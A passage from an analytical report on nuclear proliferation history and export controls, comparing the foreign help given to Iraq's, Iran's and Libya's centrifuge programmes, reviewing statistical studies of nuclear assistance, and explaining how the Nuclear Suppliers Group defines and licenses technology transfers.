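Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium during the 1980s and began serious work on centrifuges in 1987, under the engineer Mahdi Obeidi. His team made slow progress from published reports. In 1988 a German company that sold Iraq machine tools put the team in touch with Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse. Both had worked on centrifuges at MAN Technologie, a contractor to the German side of Urenco.

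The two men brought drawings to Iraq and answered questions during their visits. Karl-Heinz Schaab, another centrifuge specialist from MAN, joined them in 1989. He supplied classified documents on a more advanced machine and sold Iraq about 20 finished rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges. The IAEA, which reconstructed these events after the 1991 Gulf War, found that Iraq had run a single test machine with uranium gas in 1990.

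Schaab's rotors make it hard to judge how much the advice helped. They let Iraq test a machine before it had learned to make the most demanding part, so the 1990 result shows that Iraqi engineers could assemble and run a machine with experts at hand, but not that they could have produced thousands. The United Nations embargo of August 1990 cut off supplies and the war stopped the work before they could try. The inspectors found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by any method.

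A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999, after Brazil had refused to extradite him, and gave him a suspended prison sentence and a fine. Like Khan, he had learned the technology while working for a contractor, and the authorities caught him long after the recipient had obtained what it wanted.

Inspectors destroyed Iraq's enrichment equipment but could not be sure of finding every document. Obeidi, acting on orders, buried a set of centrifuge drawings and sample parts in his Baghdad garden, and he handed them to the Americans in 2003. Iraq had kept much of the German contribution in reusable form for twelve years without restarting the programme.

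### Iran's slow start

In 1987 Khan's network sold Iran drawings of Pakistan's basic centrifuge and some sample components. The handwritten offer that Iran later showed to the IAEA also covered a complete plant, which Iran said it had not bought. The papers included a document on shaping uranium metal, which is useful mainly for weapons. Iran said that the network had supplied this document without being asked.

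A second round of deals in the mid-1990s gave Iran another set of drawings, parts for about 500 machines and the design of a more advanced model. Iran told inspectors that it did no work on the advanced model until 2002. It had concealed the purchases for years. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that Iran admitted only in November 2003 that it had received drawings and components from middlemen.

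Inspectors learned that Iranian officials had complained about the quality of the parts in a series of meetings with the network. They found no one who had played the role in Iran that Schaab played in Iraq. Iran instead built up its own staff, partly by sending people abroad to train, most often to Russia but also to Pakistan, according to Carrigan. The training at Russian reactor sites would have been more useful for general nuclear engineering than for centrifuges.

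Iran says it first ran small tests with uranium gas in 1999. In April 2006 it announced that a cascade of 164 centrifuges had enriched uranium to the level used in reactors. It then built thousands more, designed better ones, and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021, despite sabotage and the killing of several of its scientists.

Missing tacit knowledge explains some of the delay, but perhaps not much. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost "probably weeks of working time" to the trouble with bare-handed assembly. Iran was also at war with Iraq until 1988, had to work in secret and had bought poor parts. Even with foreign drawings, Iran took nineteen years to get from its first purchase to its first working cascade of any size, about twice as long as Union Carbide's analysts had estimated for a country with some industry and no American know-how. Either the drawings saved less time than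 the analysts would have expected, or Iran did not try very hard in the early years.

### Libya's purchases

Libya bought much more than Iran did but achieved much less. The foreign expert had worked with its technicians until 1992, and from 1997 Libya obtained 20 complete centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200 from Khan's network. The network also sold Libya machine tools for a workshop where it was supposed to make its own components, and arranged training for Libyan technicians. Libya began to set up three small cascades but had completed only one, of nine machines, when it packed up the equipment in 2002 for security reasons.

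The table compares the cases. It draws mainly on IAEA reports, which for Iran and Libya rest partly on those countries' own statements.

| | Iraq | Iran | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Drawings and classified papers from German engineers | Drawings of two centrifuge models; a document on shaping uranium metal | Drawings of two centrifuge models; documents on weapon design and manufacture |
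| Human help | German specialists, on repeated visits | Meetings with suppliers; staff trained abroad | A foreign expert for about a decade; training arranged by the network |
| Parts bought | About 20 rotors, other components and machine tools | Sample parts, then parts for about 500 machines | 20 complete machines, parts for 200, and part of an order for 10,000 |
| Time to working machines | About 3 years to one test machine | About 12 years to tests with uranium gas; 19 to a cascade of 164 | Nearly 20 years to one machine |
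| Final result | No enrichment plant | Large-scale enrichment, no known weapon | No enriched uranium |

Expert advice alone was not enough. Libya had a resident specialist for ten years but little else to support his work, and it did no better than Iran. Iraq and Iran had many more engineers and a larger industrial base, so they could use drawings and advice that Libya could not.

In *Unclear Physics* (2016), a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes based on archives and interviews, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes both failures to weak state institutions. Muammar Qaddafi had dismantled much of Libya's administration, and the programme never had enough competent people to plan the work or judge its purchases. Iraq had better institutions and came much closer to a weapon, although its leaders were slow to find out how little their scientists had achieved.

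The political scientist Jacques Hymans also treats management as the main factor, but he blames leaders for interfering. He argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that scientists work best when the state respects their professional judgement, and that rulers in states with weak institutions tend to bully them or set them against one another. In Iraq, one of his main examples, the regime imprisoned two of its leading nuclear scientists around the start of 1980, then released one to run a large part of the weapon effort.

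These explanations differ over what Saddam Hussein did wrong, and a government trying to learn from Iraq's failure would draw opposite lessons from them. The difference matters less for export controls, because on either view the same drawings would help a well-run programme much more than a badly run one.

### Kroenig's count of sensitive assistance

Three cases cannot show whether foreign help usually makes a weapon more likely. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested this with data on every state from 1945 to 2000. He counted a state as a recipient of "sensitive nuclear assistance" once a capable supplier state had helped it design or build a weapon, given it a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He left out scientific exchanges, uranium mining and reactors.

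He found 12 recipients. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The other six states that acquired weapons in the period did so without such help.

Kroenig used a hazard model to estimate how far a characteristic raises or lowers the chance that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, form of government and trade, the coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093. This means that such assistance multiplies the chance by *e* to the power 2.093, or about 8.1, an increase of 711 per cent.

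The increase sounds enormous partly because the starting risk is tiny. At most nine of the model's 5,901 country-years (one country observed for one year) ended with a new nuclear power. Even multiplied by eight, the annual risk is still small, although it adds up over decades.

States seeking weapons may be more likely to look for help, in which case the help could be a sign of their ambition and have little effect of its own. Kroenig partly addressed this objection by repeating the analysis for the 18 states that had a weapon programme. The effect fell to 338 per cent but remained statistically significant. This estimate is very uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from an increase of about 12 per cent to one of about 1,600 per cent.

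Limiting the sample to states with programmes does not remove the problem, because some programmes are more serious than others. A government that has made the bomb a national priority will work harder both on its own engineering and on finding a supplier. Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a companion study, Kroenig found that states tend to give sensitive help to countries with which they share an enemy, and a country with a dangerous enemy already has a reason to want nuclear weapons.

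As a further check, Kroenig matched recipients with non-recipients that were similar in wealth, industry, rivalries and other respects, and the estimated effect rose to roughly 1,200 per cent. The matching makes it less likely that the result comes from comparing, say, Israel with states that had no rivals. But he could match only on characteristics he had measured, which did not include determination.

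The result also depends on three of the 156 countries studied. It held when Kroenig removed China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but it lost statistical significance when he removed any two of them. He calls this "not terribly surprising", since only one successful recipient would be left.

### What the count leaves out

Kroenig's definition is poorly suited to studying know-how because it covers transfers by states and does not separate knowledge from equipment. His list of cases leaves out Schaab and his colleagues. It includes Iraq for Italian help with reprocessing in 1976, which played little part in the centrifuge work. The list also omits Fuchs's help to the Soviet Union and Britain. Counting these cases as foreign help would change which states appear to have succeeded without it.

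Pakistan is listed as a recipient of French and Chinese help, but it also had the designs Khan stole, so we cannot judge from its success how much official assistance achieves alone.

Kroenig's case descriptions do not always match his data. He writes that Egypt made no progress because suppliers repeatedly turned it away, yet his own list of recipients shows France helping Egypt with reprocessing in 1980. He also treats the Khan network's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea as Pakistani state policy, although Pakistan's government denied transferring technology to Libya and blamed any sales to Iran on people seeking profit. Counting these sales as state policy probably does not make his result look stronger, since none of the three buyers had a weapon by 2000.

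Kroenig's yes-or-no measure of foreign help is crude because it gives Brazil the same score as Israel, which received much more. West Germany supplied Brazil with an enrichment process in the 1970s that proved uneconomic, and the Brazilian navy later developed centrifuges separately. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained Israeli scientists at French sites, provided a weapon design and let Israelis observe its nuclear tests.

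Even so, all three successful recipients had a government supplier that helped to build facilities and taught people to run them. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully operational, and the Soviet Union trained Chinese staff as well as sending plant components. Khan's network mostly sold goods to Iran and Libya and left them to use the goods on their own.

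### Civilian help and its disputed effects

Sensitive assistance is rare, and suppliers already try to restrict it. Most nuclear cooperation is civilian, and much of it involves knowledge, including the kind of training that Carrigan considers the main channel. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that recipients were more likely to start a weapon programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He warned that even training and research reactors carry this risk, and wrote that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

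The IAEA also gives member states equipment, training and advice for peaceful uses of nuclear technology, including medicine and farming, through its technical cooperation programme. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) used data on these projects since 1972 to test whether recipients were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They found a substantial and statistically significant association for projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. They argue that such help makes a weapons programme cheaper to pursue.

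| Study | Help measured | Years | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance from states | 1945–2000 | Acquiring a weapon | Risk up 711 per cent; up 338 per cent among states with programmes |
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | 1950–2000 | Starting a programme; acquiring a weapon | Both more likely, especially under threat |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical cooperation | From 1972 | Seeking a weapon | More likely with fuel-cycle projects |

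In Kroenig's data, by contrast, having ever received foreign help to build a civilian research or power reactor was negatively associated with acquiring weapons in every model, and significantly so in some. He suggested that states might be giving up weapons in exchange for peaceful technology, as the Treaty intended. He later contributed to *Correspondence* (Bluth and colleagues, 2010), a set of published responses to Fuhrmann's article.

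Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Fuhrmann counted agreements, which vary widely in what they promise and do not always lead to deliveries. Kroenig recorded only whether a state had ever had help with a reactor, so one small research reactor counted as much as a whole power programme. The outcomes they measured also overlap only partly. Civilian training could tempt more governments to start a weapons programme without helping many of them succeed.

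Cause and effect are as hard to separate here as in Kroenig's main result. A government considering a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements and ask the IAEA for fuel-cycle projects, because both give it cover and trained staff. Brown and Kaplow's finding would be expected whether the projects encouraged weapon programmes or would-be proliferators asked for the most useful projects. In the second case, refusing the projects could still slow weapon programmes but would not reduce the number of governments that want weapons.

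Other researchers doubt that civilian programmes often lead to weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepts that an energy programme adds technical capacity but argues that its political effects work against proliferation. He reasons that other governments are more likely to notice a weapon effort alongside it, and that a country that relies on foreign fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions. By contrast, Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, warned in the 1970s that nuclear energy offered "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons".

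Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that studies of assistance have drawn attention away from its benefits for non-proliferation. A supplier can ask for safeguards and treaty commitments in return, and has less to bargain with once it stops supplying. Fuhrmann's results do not refute this, because he compared states that received more or less help in a world where civilian cooperation was available. Without that cooperation, fewer states might have signed the Treaty.

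The statistics may also become outdated quickly. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell retested factors from earlier studies and found that few of them gave consistent results across different models or improved predictions much. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built models on one period, tested how well they predicted others, and concluded that the causes of proliferation have changed over time. An average for 1945 to 2000 combines the years before and after the Treaty and the suppliers' guidelines, so it might be a poor guide to the effect of a transfer now.

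### Help that sets a programme back

Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that states without deep experience would still struggle after receiving foreign assistance because they lacked tacit knowledge, as Kroenig acknowledges. His later chapter *Stop Helping Me* (2013) goes further and argues that assistance can impede a programme.

In Libya, buying complete machines let officials put off the harder job of building an organisation that could make and maintain them. The order for 10,000 centrifuges tied the programme to a supplier who had not delivered the rotating parts. Iran spent years dealing with poor components that a better-organised programme might have rejected sooner. Foreign help can also commit a country to the wrong technology, as it did in Brazil.

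But Libya might have made no progress at all on its own, and Iran eventually built a large industry from designs that had first given it trouble. Showing that the help was harmful would require knowing how both countries would have fared without it. Kroenig faces the same difficulty when he credits foreign help with the successes.

Hymans's figures suggest that the bomb has become harder to get. In a 2012 article, *Botching the Bomb*, he counted seven states that began dedicated weapon programmes before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Machine tools, computers and published science were all improving over this period, which should have made the work easier.

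Hymans attributes the change to management, because more of the later programmes were in badly governed states. Lisa Langdon Koch gives more credit to supply controls. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), she argues that they seldom stop a determined state directly but force it to take slower and more expensive routes. The delay also gives the state's leaders chances to reconsider.

The timing does not show which explanation is right, because suppliers tightened their controls in the same decade that the weaker states began their programmes. Both are probably partly right. Controls hinder a badly run programme more than a well-run one, because the badly run programme has more trouble finding substitutes for what it cannot buy. Koch's argument does not depend on the knowledge itself staying secret. Iran had its drawings by 1987 but still needed parts, materials and time.

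### Who gains most

In Kroenig's model, industry mattered more than assistance. States that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 30 times the risk of acquiring a weapon as other states. States that received sensitive assistance had eight times the risk of those that did not. The industrial measure is rough, and large countries meet it more easily than small ones. But the result is consistent with the cases, in which the country with the least industry and the weakest institutions made the worst use of what it received.

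This suggests that foreign know-how adds most for countries with moderate technical capability. Advanced industrial countries could develop a basic centrifuge themselves, as Kemp argues, so a drawing only saves them some time. Libya could do little even with complete machines. Iraq and Iran had enough engineers to follow a proven design but too little experience to produce one quickly, and refusing to transfer know-how is most likely to matter for countries like these.

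For those countries, the most valuable help seems to have been prolonged work with people who had already built the same technology, together with parts that local industry could not yet make. German engineers gave Iraq this combination, and France gave it to Israel on a much larger scale. Because the recipients that did well generally had both advice and parts, the evidence does not show how much each contributed. A control that stopped only one of them would still have made the other less useful.

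Drawings on their own are less useful at first, but they stay useful for years. Iran had achieved little with its purchase after ten years, but it had a working cascade after nineteen. A licensing official in 1997 who judged the danger by what Iran had built by then would have badly underestimated it.

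## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group defines and controls technology

National law determines whether a drawing or a training course needs an export licence. But the 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have agreed on a common definition of "technology" and common conditions for transferring it. They publish these in two sets of guidelines. Part 1 covers the trigger list of specifically nuclear items, and Part 2 covers the dual-use list of items that also have ordinary industrial uses.

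Both sets of guidelines concern peaceful trade, so neither list includes nuclear weapons. Governments rely mainly on Article I of the Treaty and on national secrecy laws to stop the spread of weapon designs like the ones Libya bought. The group's rules matter most for knowledge of how to make fissile material and run reactors.

### The definition, word by word

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) define technology as "specific information required" for the "development", "production" or "use" of an item on the trigger list. "Development" covers every stage before production, from early design research to testing prototypes. "Production" runs from construction and manufacture to inspection and quality assurance. "Use" means operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing the item.

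The list of uses now ends with "overhaul or refurbishing", but in the 1995 edition it ended with "overhaul and refurbishing". An exporter could have read the earlier wording as covering only information sufficient for all the listed activities together, so that a repair manual on its own would not count. The current wording covers information needed for any one of them.

The guidelines define "development", "production" and "use" but not "specific" or "required". A general account of how centrifuges separate gases would help someone build one, but it may not count as "specific" because it does not describe a particular machine. "Required" could mean only information the recipient cannot do without, or anything that makes the work easier. Two governments could therefore apply the same definition in good faith and reach different decisions about the same document.

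The information can take the form of technical data or technical assistance. Technical assistance includes "skills" and "working knowledge", which is as close as the guidelines come to mentioning tacit knowledge. The group separately controls software especially designed or prepared for a listed item, under the same principles.

The definition refers to listed items, so it can miss knowledge that would serve equally well for unlisted ones. Laboratories separate isotopes of many elements for medicine and research, sometimes with machines much like those that enrich uranium. The trigger list covers the uranium machines. A general note therefore calls for suppliers to review their laws and secrecy rules for the other work too, and states that in some cases this work needs essentially the same protection.

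### A textbook, a drawing, a course and a repair

A textbook that anyone can buy is exempt because its contents are public. A professor who teaches from it is providing technical assistance in the form of instruction, but the information is still public. If the professor adds unpublished details from an earlier job at a reprocessing plant, sharing them could require a licence.

An unpublished construction drawing of the same plant is the easiest case, because it is technical data about a listed plant and a builder would need it. Suppliers should scrutinize it as closely as the plant itself.

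In 1981, a West European company gave Libya drawings while bidding to build a uranium conversion plant. The original 1978 rules did not cover conversion plants or their designs, but the current list includes conversion plants, so the drawings would now be controlled. The UK government's *Export of technology* explains that firms need a licence to send controlled technology overseas, even for a bid or tender.

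A course that teaches staff to operate a reprocessing plant is technical assistance for "use", but a chemistry degree is not, because it has no specific connection with a listed item. Fluorine chemistry matters for centrifuge work, yet the Libyan scientists who went abroad to study it in the 1980s would probably not have needed a licence even under today's definition. If Carrigan is right that know-how is transferred mainly through training abroad, the definition leaves a good part of that training uncontrolled.

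An engineer who shows local staff how to repair a reactor's coolant pump passes on technology for "use". If the same engineer repairs the pump alone, there may be nothing to license except the spare parts, because the definition covers information and not labour. This makes more sense if the supplier is worried about copying than if it is worried about what the plant will produce once it is running again.

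### Public information and basic research

The guidelines treat technology as in the public domain if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction. Technology that meets this definition is exempt from control however dangerous it is, including Zippe's 1960 report, which helped Iraqi engineers. The exemption is mostly a practical concession, since a licence requirement would not stop anyone from reading a published report.

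The definition does not specify who must make the information available. If a thief posts a stolen centrifuge drawing online, readers can copy it freely, but the owner never agreed to release it. Judge Warren faced a similar problem with the mistakenly declassified reports in the *Progressive* case, but the NSG's text has no rule for such cases. Oddly, the definition also means that a scientist might need a licence to send a draft to a colleague abroad, but not to send the same text after a journal has printed it.

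The other exemption covers basic scientific research, meaning work done "principally" to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". This test depends on the purpose of the work, whereas Marshall's rule for American centrifuge research depended on what the work made possible. A test of purpose gives scientists more freedom, but it could also exempt a discovery with obvious military value if the researchers were motivated only by curiosity.

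Much university research has both theoretical and practical aims, which makes the exemption hard to apply. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group of governments that restricts missile exports, uses the same two exemptions. *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (2024), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists applying them to academic work as one of that regime's key challenges.

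Suppliers promise to treat all other technology as strictly as the item it belongs to, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". A country whose laws do not let officials license conversations or teaching can therefore leave both uncontrolled and still follow the guidelines. The current wording would have better accommodated Belgium, Japan and Switzerland, which admitted in 1978 that they lacked the necessary laws. The guidelines also call for licensing regulations, enforcement measures and penalties, but they set no minimum for what those laws should cover when no goods are involved.

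### From the 1978 text to the current one

The suppliers who wrote the first guidelines knew that their definition of technology was narrow. It covered only recorded data, and only for three kinds of plant. In another paragraph of the 1978 text, published by the IAEA, they asked each supplier to be prudent about the risk that other technology transfers might lead to nuclear material outside safeguards. This left reactor designs, among other technology, to each supplier's prudence.

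The group was then inactive until 1991. In 1992 it adopted the dual-use guidelines, partly because a Treaty member (evidently Iraq) had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make trigger-list items. These guidelines, known as Part 2, defined technology more strictly than Part 1. So for a time, a drawing of a dual-use machine tool could need a licence when a drawing of a reactor did not.

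The governments disagreed about whether to bring Part 1 into line. In a letter in a British Foreign Office file, summarised in *Pages 80-81 from FCO 177-1350*, the sender favoured making the two definitions identical "without exception", arguing that specific information about trigger-list equipment can be more important to a would-be nuclear state than the equipment. There was also a concern about TACIS, the European aid programme for the former Soviet republics, which seems to have been that a broad definition would hinder technical help European governments had already promised. The sender thought the group's new safeguards policy left enough flexibility to keep those promises.

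The supporters of a broader definition largely succeeded. The IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995) records the decision to apply the guidelines to technology directly associated with any trigger-list item. The same edition contains the definition and exemptions that the group still used, with only small changes, in 2023.

| | 1978 | 1995 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of knowledge | Recorded data | Data and technical assistance | Data and technical assistance |
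| Items covered | Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants | Everything on the trigger list | Everything on the trigger list |
| Test | The supplier considers the data important | Someone needs it for development, production or use | As in 1995, but any one kind of use is enough |
| Exemptions | Published data | Public domain; basic research | Public domain; basic research |
| Later plants in the recipient country | Safeguards on plants of the same type, with a presumption of copying for at least 20 years | Same-type rule kept; safeguards on all the country's nuclear material | Safeguards on all the country's nuclear material |

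The last row shows one way the written rules became less strict: the 2023 edition no longer contains the presumption of copying. Suppliers do not need it for most purposes, because since 1992 a recipient without nuclear weapons has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, regardless of where a plant's design came from.

But the presumption would still be useful if a country ended its safeguards agreement, for example after leaving the Treaty. Recipients promise that if this happens, they will accept safeguards on whatever they received, including technology, and on anything produced or used in connection with it. A government could then claim it had designed its second enrichment plant independently. Under the old rule that claim was irrelevant, but now the supplier might have to disprove it.

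Both parts have changed since the 2023 edition. The group updated the Part 2 control list in July 2025, and on 21 April 2026 the IAEA published new consolidated editions of both parts with the changes agreed in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In a presentation to the Treaty's review conference that May, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) described one change from 2025, which altered the temperature range for a type of turbine on the dual-use list and added helium. This affects know-how only indirectly, because changing a listed item also changes which technology is controlled.

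### Who may receive enrichment and reprocessing technology

In 1978 the suppliers promised only to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Criteria have since replaced this vague promise, and they appear in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011) and in paragraph 6 of the current guidelines.

A recipient must be a party to the Treaty and comply with it fully, and the IAEA must not have reported it for a serious breach of safeguards. It must follow the NSG's guidelines and have told the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. It also needs an agreement with the supplier's government covering peaceful use, permanent safeguards and retransfer, and must accept agreed security and safety standards. Suppliers should be especially cautious if more than one NSG member has refused dual-use exports to organisations in the recipient country.

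The country must also have in force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. Until it does, a regional inspection system approved by the IAEA's board can be enough, which suits Argentina and Brazil because they run one together.

These criteria work best against countries that others already distrust. Libya was a Treaty member, and before 2003 it would have seemed to meet the compliance criteria because the IAEA had not yet discovered its secret work. The Additional Protocol is the most useful safeguard against a similar case, since it gives inspectors a better chance of finding undeclared activities. Suppliers can also refuse a country that meets every criterion. Under a principle adopted in 1994, they should approve a transfer only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

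In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Treaty. Suppliers agreed to allow exports to India's safeguarded civilian plants, including related technology, but only if each transfer satisfies the rest of the guidelines. Because paragraph 6 now requires Treaty membership, India can buy reactor technology from the group's members but not enrichment or reprocessing technology.

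### Passing the knowledge on again

Under paragraph 9, a recipient can pass on trigger list items and their associated technology only if the new recipient gives the same assurances as the first. This also applies to items made with the help of transferred technology, so a country that learns to make reactor parts from a supplier's drawings cannot export those parts without conditions.

For enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water, the original supplier must also consent to any retransfer. This applies to know-how and equipment, and to any plant or equipment of the same type derived from the original transfer. For less sensitive items, the supplier's consent is needed only if the country passing them on does not require full safeguards from its customers. The dual-use rules also cover copies. An older edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use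 Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* calls for an assurance that neither the transfer nor "any replica thereof" will be used for a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded plant.

A government can keep such a promise more easily about a plant than about an engineer. If an engineer who trained on imported equipment takes a job in a third country, the knowledge has been transferred again, but the government that gave the assurance may not have known about the job or had the legal power to prevent it. The original supplier is even less likely to know. The consent right is therefore most useful for open deals between governments, which Khan's sales to Iran and Libya were not.

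### Selling a plant without the knowledge to copy it

Paragraph 7, which covers enrichment, also limits what a buyer can learn. Suppliers should avoid passing on "enabling design and manufacturing technology" as far as practicable, and should sell equipment or a working plant only on terms that do not let the buyer reproduce it. The buyer and its regulators still get the information needed to install, safely run and license the plant. Suppliers should also seek a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent and, as far as possible, design the plant so that it cannot exceed that level.

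Urenco's plant near Eunice, New Mexico, which opened in 2010, is an example of this. Its centrifuges came from Enrichment Technology Company, a European manufacturer that Urenco jointly owned with a French nuclear company. The manufacturer kept the knowledge of how to design and make the machines. The plant's staff know how to run the cascades and handle problems, but they do not need to know how to make a rotor. American regulators can examine anything relevant to safety and security.

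IAEA inspectors can also do their job at centrifuge plants without knowing the manufacturing secrets. They account for the uranium and check how far the plant enriches it by measuring material, taking samples and visiting the cascade halls. Under paragraph 7, the supplier and the host government should consult the IAEA before construction starts, so that the design makes inspection easier.

Urenco's New Mexico plant is a weak test of whether black-box supply prevents copying. The guidelines apply mainly to transfers to countries without nuclear weapons, so they did not oblige Urenco's governments to impose black-box terms on the United States. American engineers had also been building their own centrifuges since 1960. Secrecy at the plant protects a commercial advantage as well as preventing proliferation, and the United States has little reason to break its promises.

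A less trustworthy host could seize the plant and take a machine apart. It would have finished components, and probably good measurements, but not the manufacturing methods. Experience suggests this is a serious obstacle. Libya never managed to copy its 20 complete centrifuges, and Khan still wanted help with mass production even though he had detailed drawings. A country with a strong precision industry would get further, but it would also lose its supplier of spare parts and attract attention.

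Black-box terms also do not prevent leaks on the supplier's side. Paragraph 7 lets partners in a joint enrichment company share the enabling technology among themselves, and recognises that such companies rely on chains of equipment makers. Khan got his designs while working for a contractor to such a partnership, so a rule about what customers may learn would not have affected him. Under the guidelines, suppliers should satisfy themselves that the recipient's security is at least as good as their own, but security in Amsterdam in 1974 was weak enough that matching it would have required little.

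The full black-box terms apply to methods that had enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, and so to gas centrifuges. For newer methods, probably including the SILEX laser process, companies from different countries can develop the technology together and share what they learn. Exports of the resulting plants and equipment come under the stricter terms before the companies deploy a prototype. Like Marshall's rule, this leaves early work freer and tightens control as the method comes closer to being useful. The group reviews the arrangement every five years. Speaking on behalf of the group's chair, Tropepi (2026) reported in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that the review endorsed in 2024 had found no need for changes.

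As a concession to buyers, paragraph 7 also makes any country that meets the criteria in paragraph 6 eligible for enrichment plants, and suppliers may not use the special terms to take away its rights under Article IV. But a country that wanted to learn how to make centrifuges could reasonably object that a black-box plant gives it enriched uranium but very little "scientific and technological information".

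### Forty-eight sets of national rules

The guidelines are not legally binding. According to the group's account, published by the IAEA, members commit to applying the rules through national law, and each decides licence applications itself. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Its committees meet to exchange information and discuss changes, and none is responsible for auditing how members license know-how.

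Members tell each other when they refuse a dual-use export, and the others should not approve the same transfer without consulting the government that refused. This keeps a buyer from simply trying the next supplier. The system has a gap for know-how, because a government can only refuse a transfer if someone applies for a licence. If a consultant never thinks to apply, there is no refusal to report to other members.

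Any change to the guidelines needs unanimous consent, so any one of the 48 members can block it. This helps explain why the text leaves so much to national discretion, since a government is more likely to accept a rule that exempts whatever its own law does not allow. It also means that a majority that wanted easier sales could not loosen the existing rules on its own. Members can still agree to relax a rule, as they did for India in 2008.

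Even the lists can differ from one country to another. The group announces changes after each annual meeting, and the IAEA publishes them together every three years. Each government chooses whether to adopt the changes when they are announced or when they are published. Two members could therefore disagree for a year or more about whether the same drawing is controlled, without either being in breach.

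Countries also divide the work differently among their agencies. In the United States, the Energy Department regulates nuclear technology and assistance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates equipment and material, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. A company that sells a pump and sends someone to explain how it works may therefore have to deal with two agencies.

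Electronic storage is another source of disagreement. Britain treats the intended recipient's location as the destination of a transfer, regardless of where the data is stored or which route it takes. This rule is sensible, but the NSG's definitions don't set it as a common standard. SIPRI (2018) found that cloud computing had raised difficult questions about whether, how and when export controls apply.

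Nuclear companies complain that uneven rules hinder legitimate work. The World Nuclear Association's *Export Controls Report* gives the example of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which power plants help each other with safety. Its experts cannot always communicate directly with a plant that needs assistance. The World Nuclear Association represents the industry and has an interest in lighter regulation, but the example is fair, because advice on repairing a reactor is technology for "use" whether it is given for profit or to prevent an accident.

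Enforcement is even harder when there is no shipment to inspect. Customs officers at Amsterdam's airport could send a box of steel tubes back to Van Doorne's, but they could not have stopped technical information passed on by telephone. European governments were still discussing the problem in December 2005, when the Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005) recorded the work done "so far" on applying intangible controls under a regulation dating from 2000.

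The suppliers had recognised the difficulty much earlier. A British file, summarised in *Pages 17-20 from FCO 177-1373* (2023), contains a proposal to discuss controls on training courses and fellowships, exchange information about national practice and look at possible leaks. For a long time, though, the group published little guidance on these subjects. An older version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's public list, *National Practices*, includes papers on corporate compliance, brokering, government assurances and raising awareness, but none on intangible transfers.

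The Nuclear Suppliers Group's current list of *Good Practices* includes a paper on practical measures and considerations for limiting unlicensed transfers of sensitive technology. Several member governments developed it, and all members endorsed it at their meeting in Cape Town in July 2025. The group describes that decision as completing a review, which suggests that members had been using an earlier version among themselves. Publication should help most in countries that are still writing their rules, including those outside the group. But the paper is advice, so it does not oblige members that do not license training or consulting to start doing so.

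## Licensing technical assistance and electronic transfers

For decades, the United States has required permission for nuclear training and consulting abroad. An engineer who has retired from an American reactor company may need permission from the Energy Department to spend a few weeks advising a foreign firm that is building a reactor, even if he ships nothing and discloses no classified information. The department's rules on such help are in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

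Part 810 implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in making "special nuclear material" abroad without authorization. The term covers plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Power reactors produce plutonium, so advice on building one comes under this section even if the customer only wants electricity.

### Who and what the rule covers

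The current version of the rule, the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), applies to every person under American jurisdiction, including companies, universities and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. A company is also responsible for its contractors and licensees abroad, to the extent that it controls what they do. The engineer is covered even though he is retired, wherever he gives the advice.

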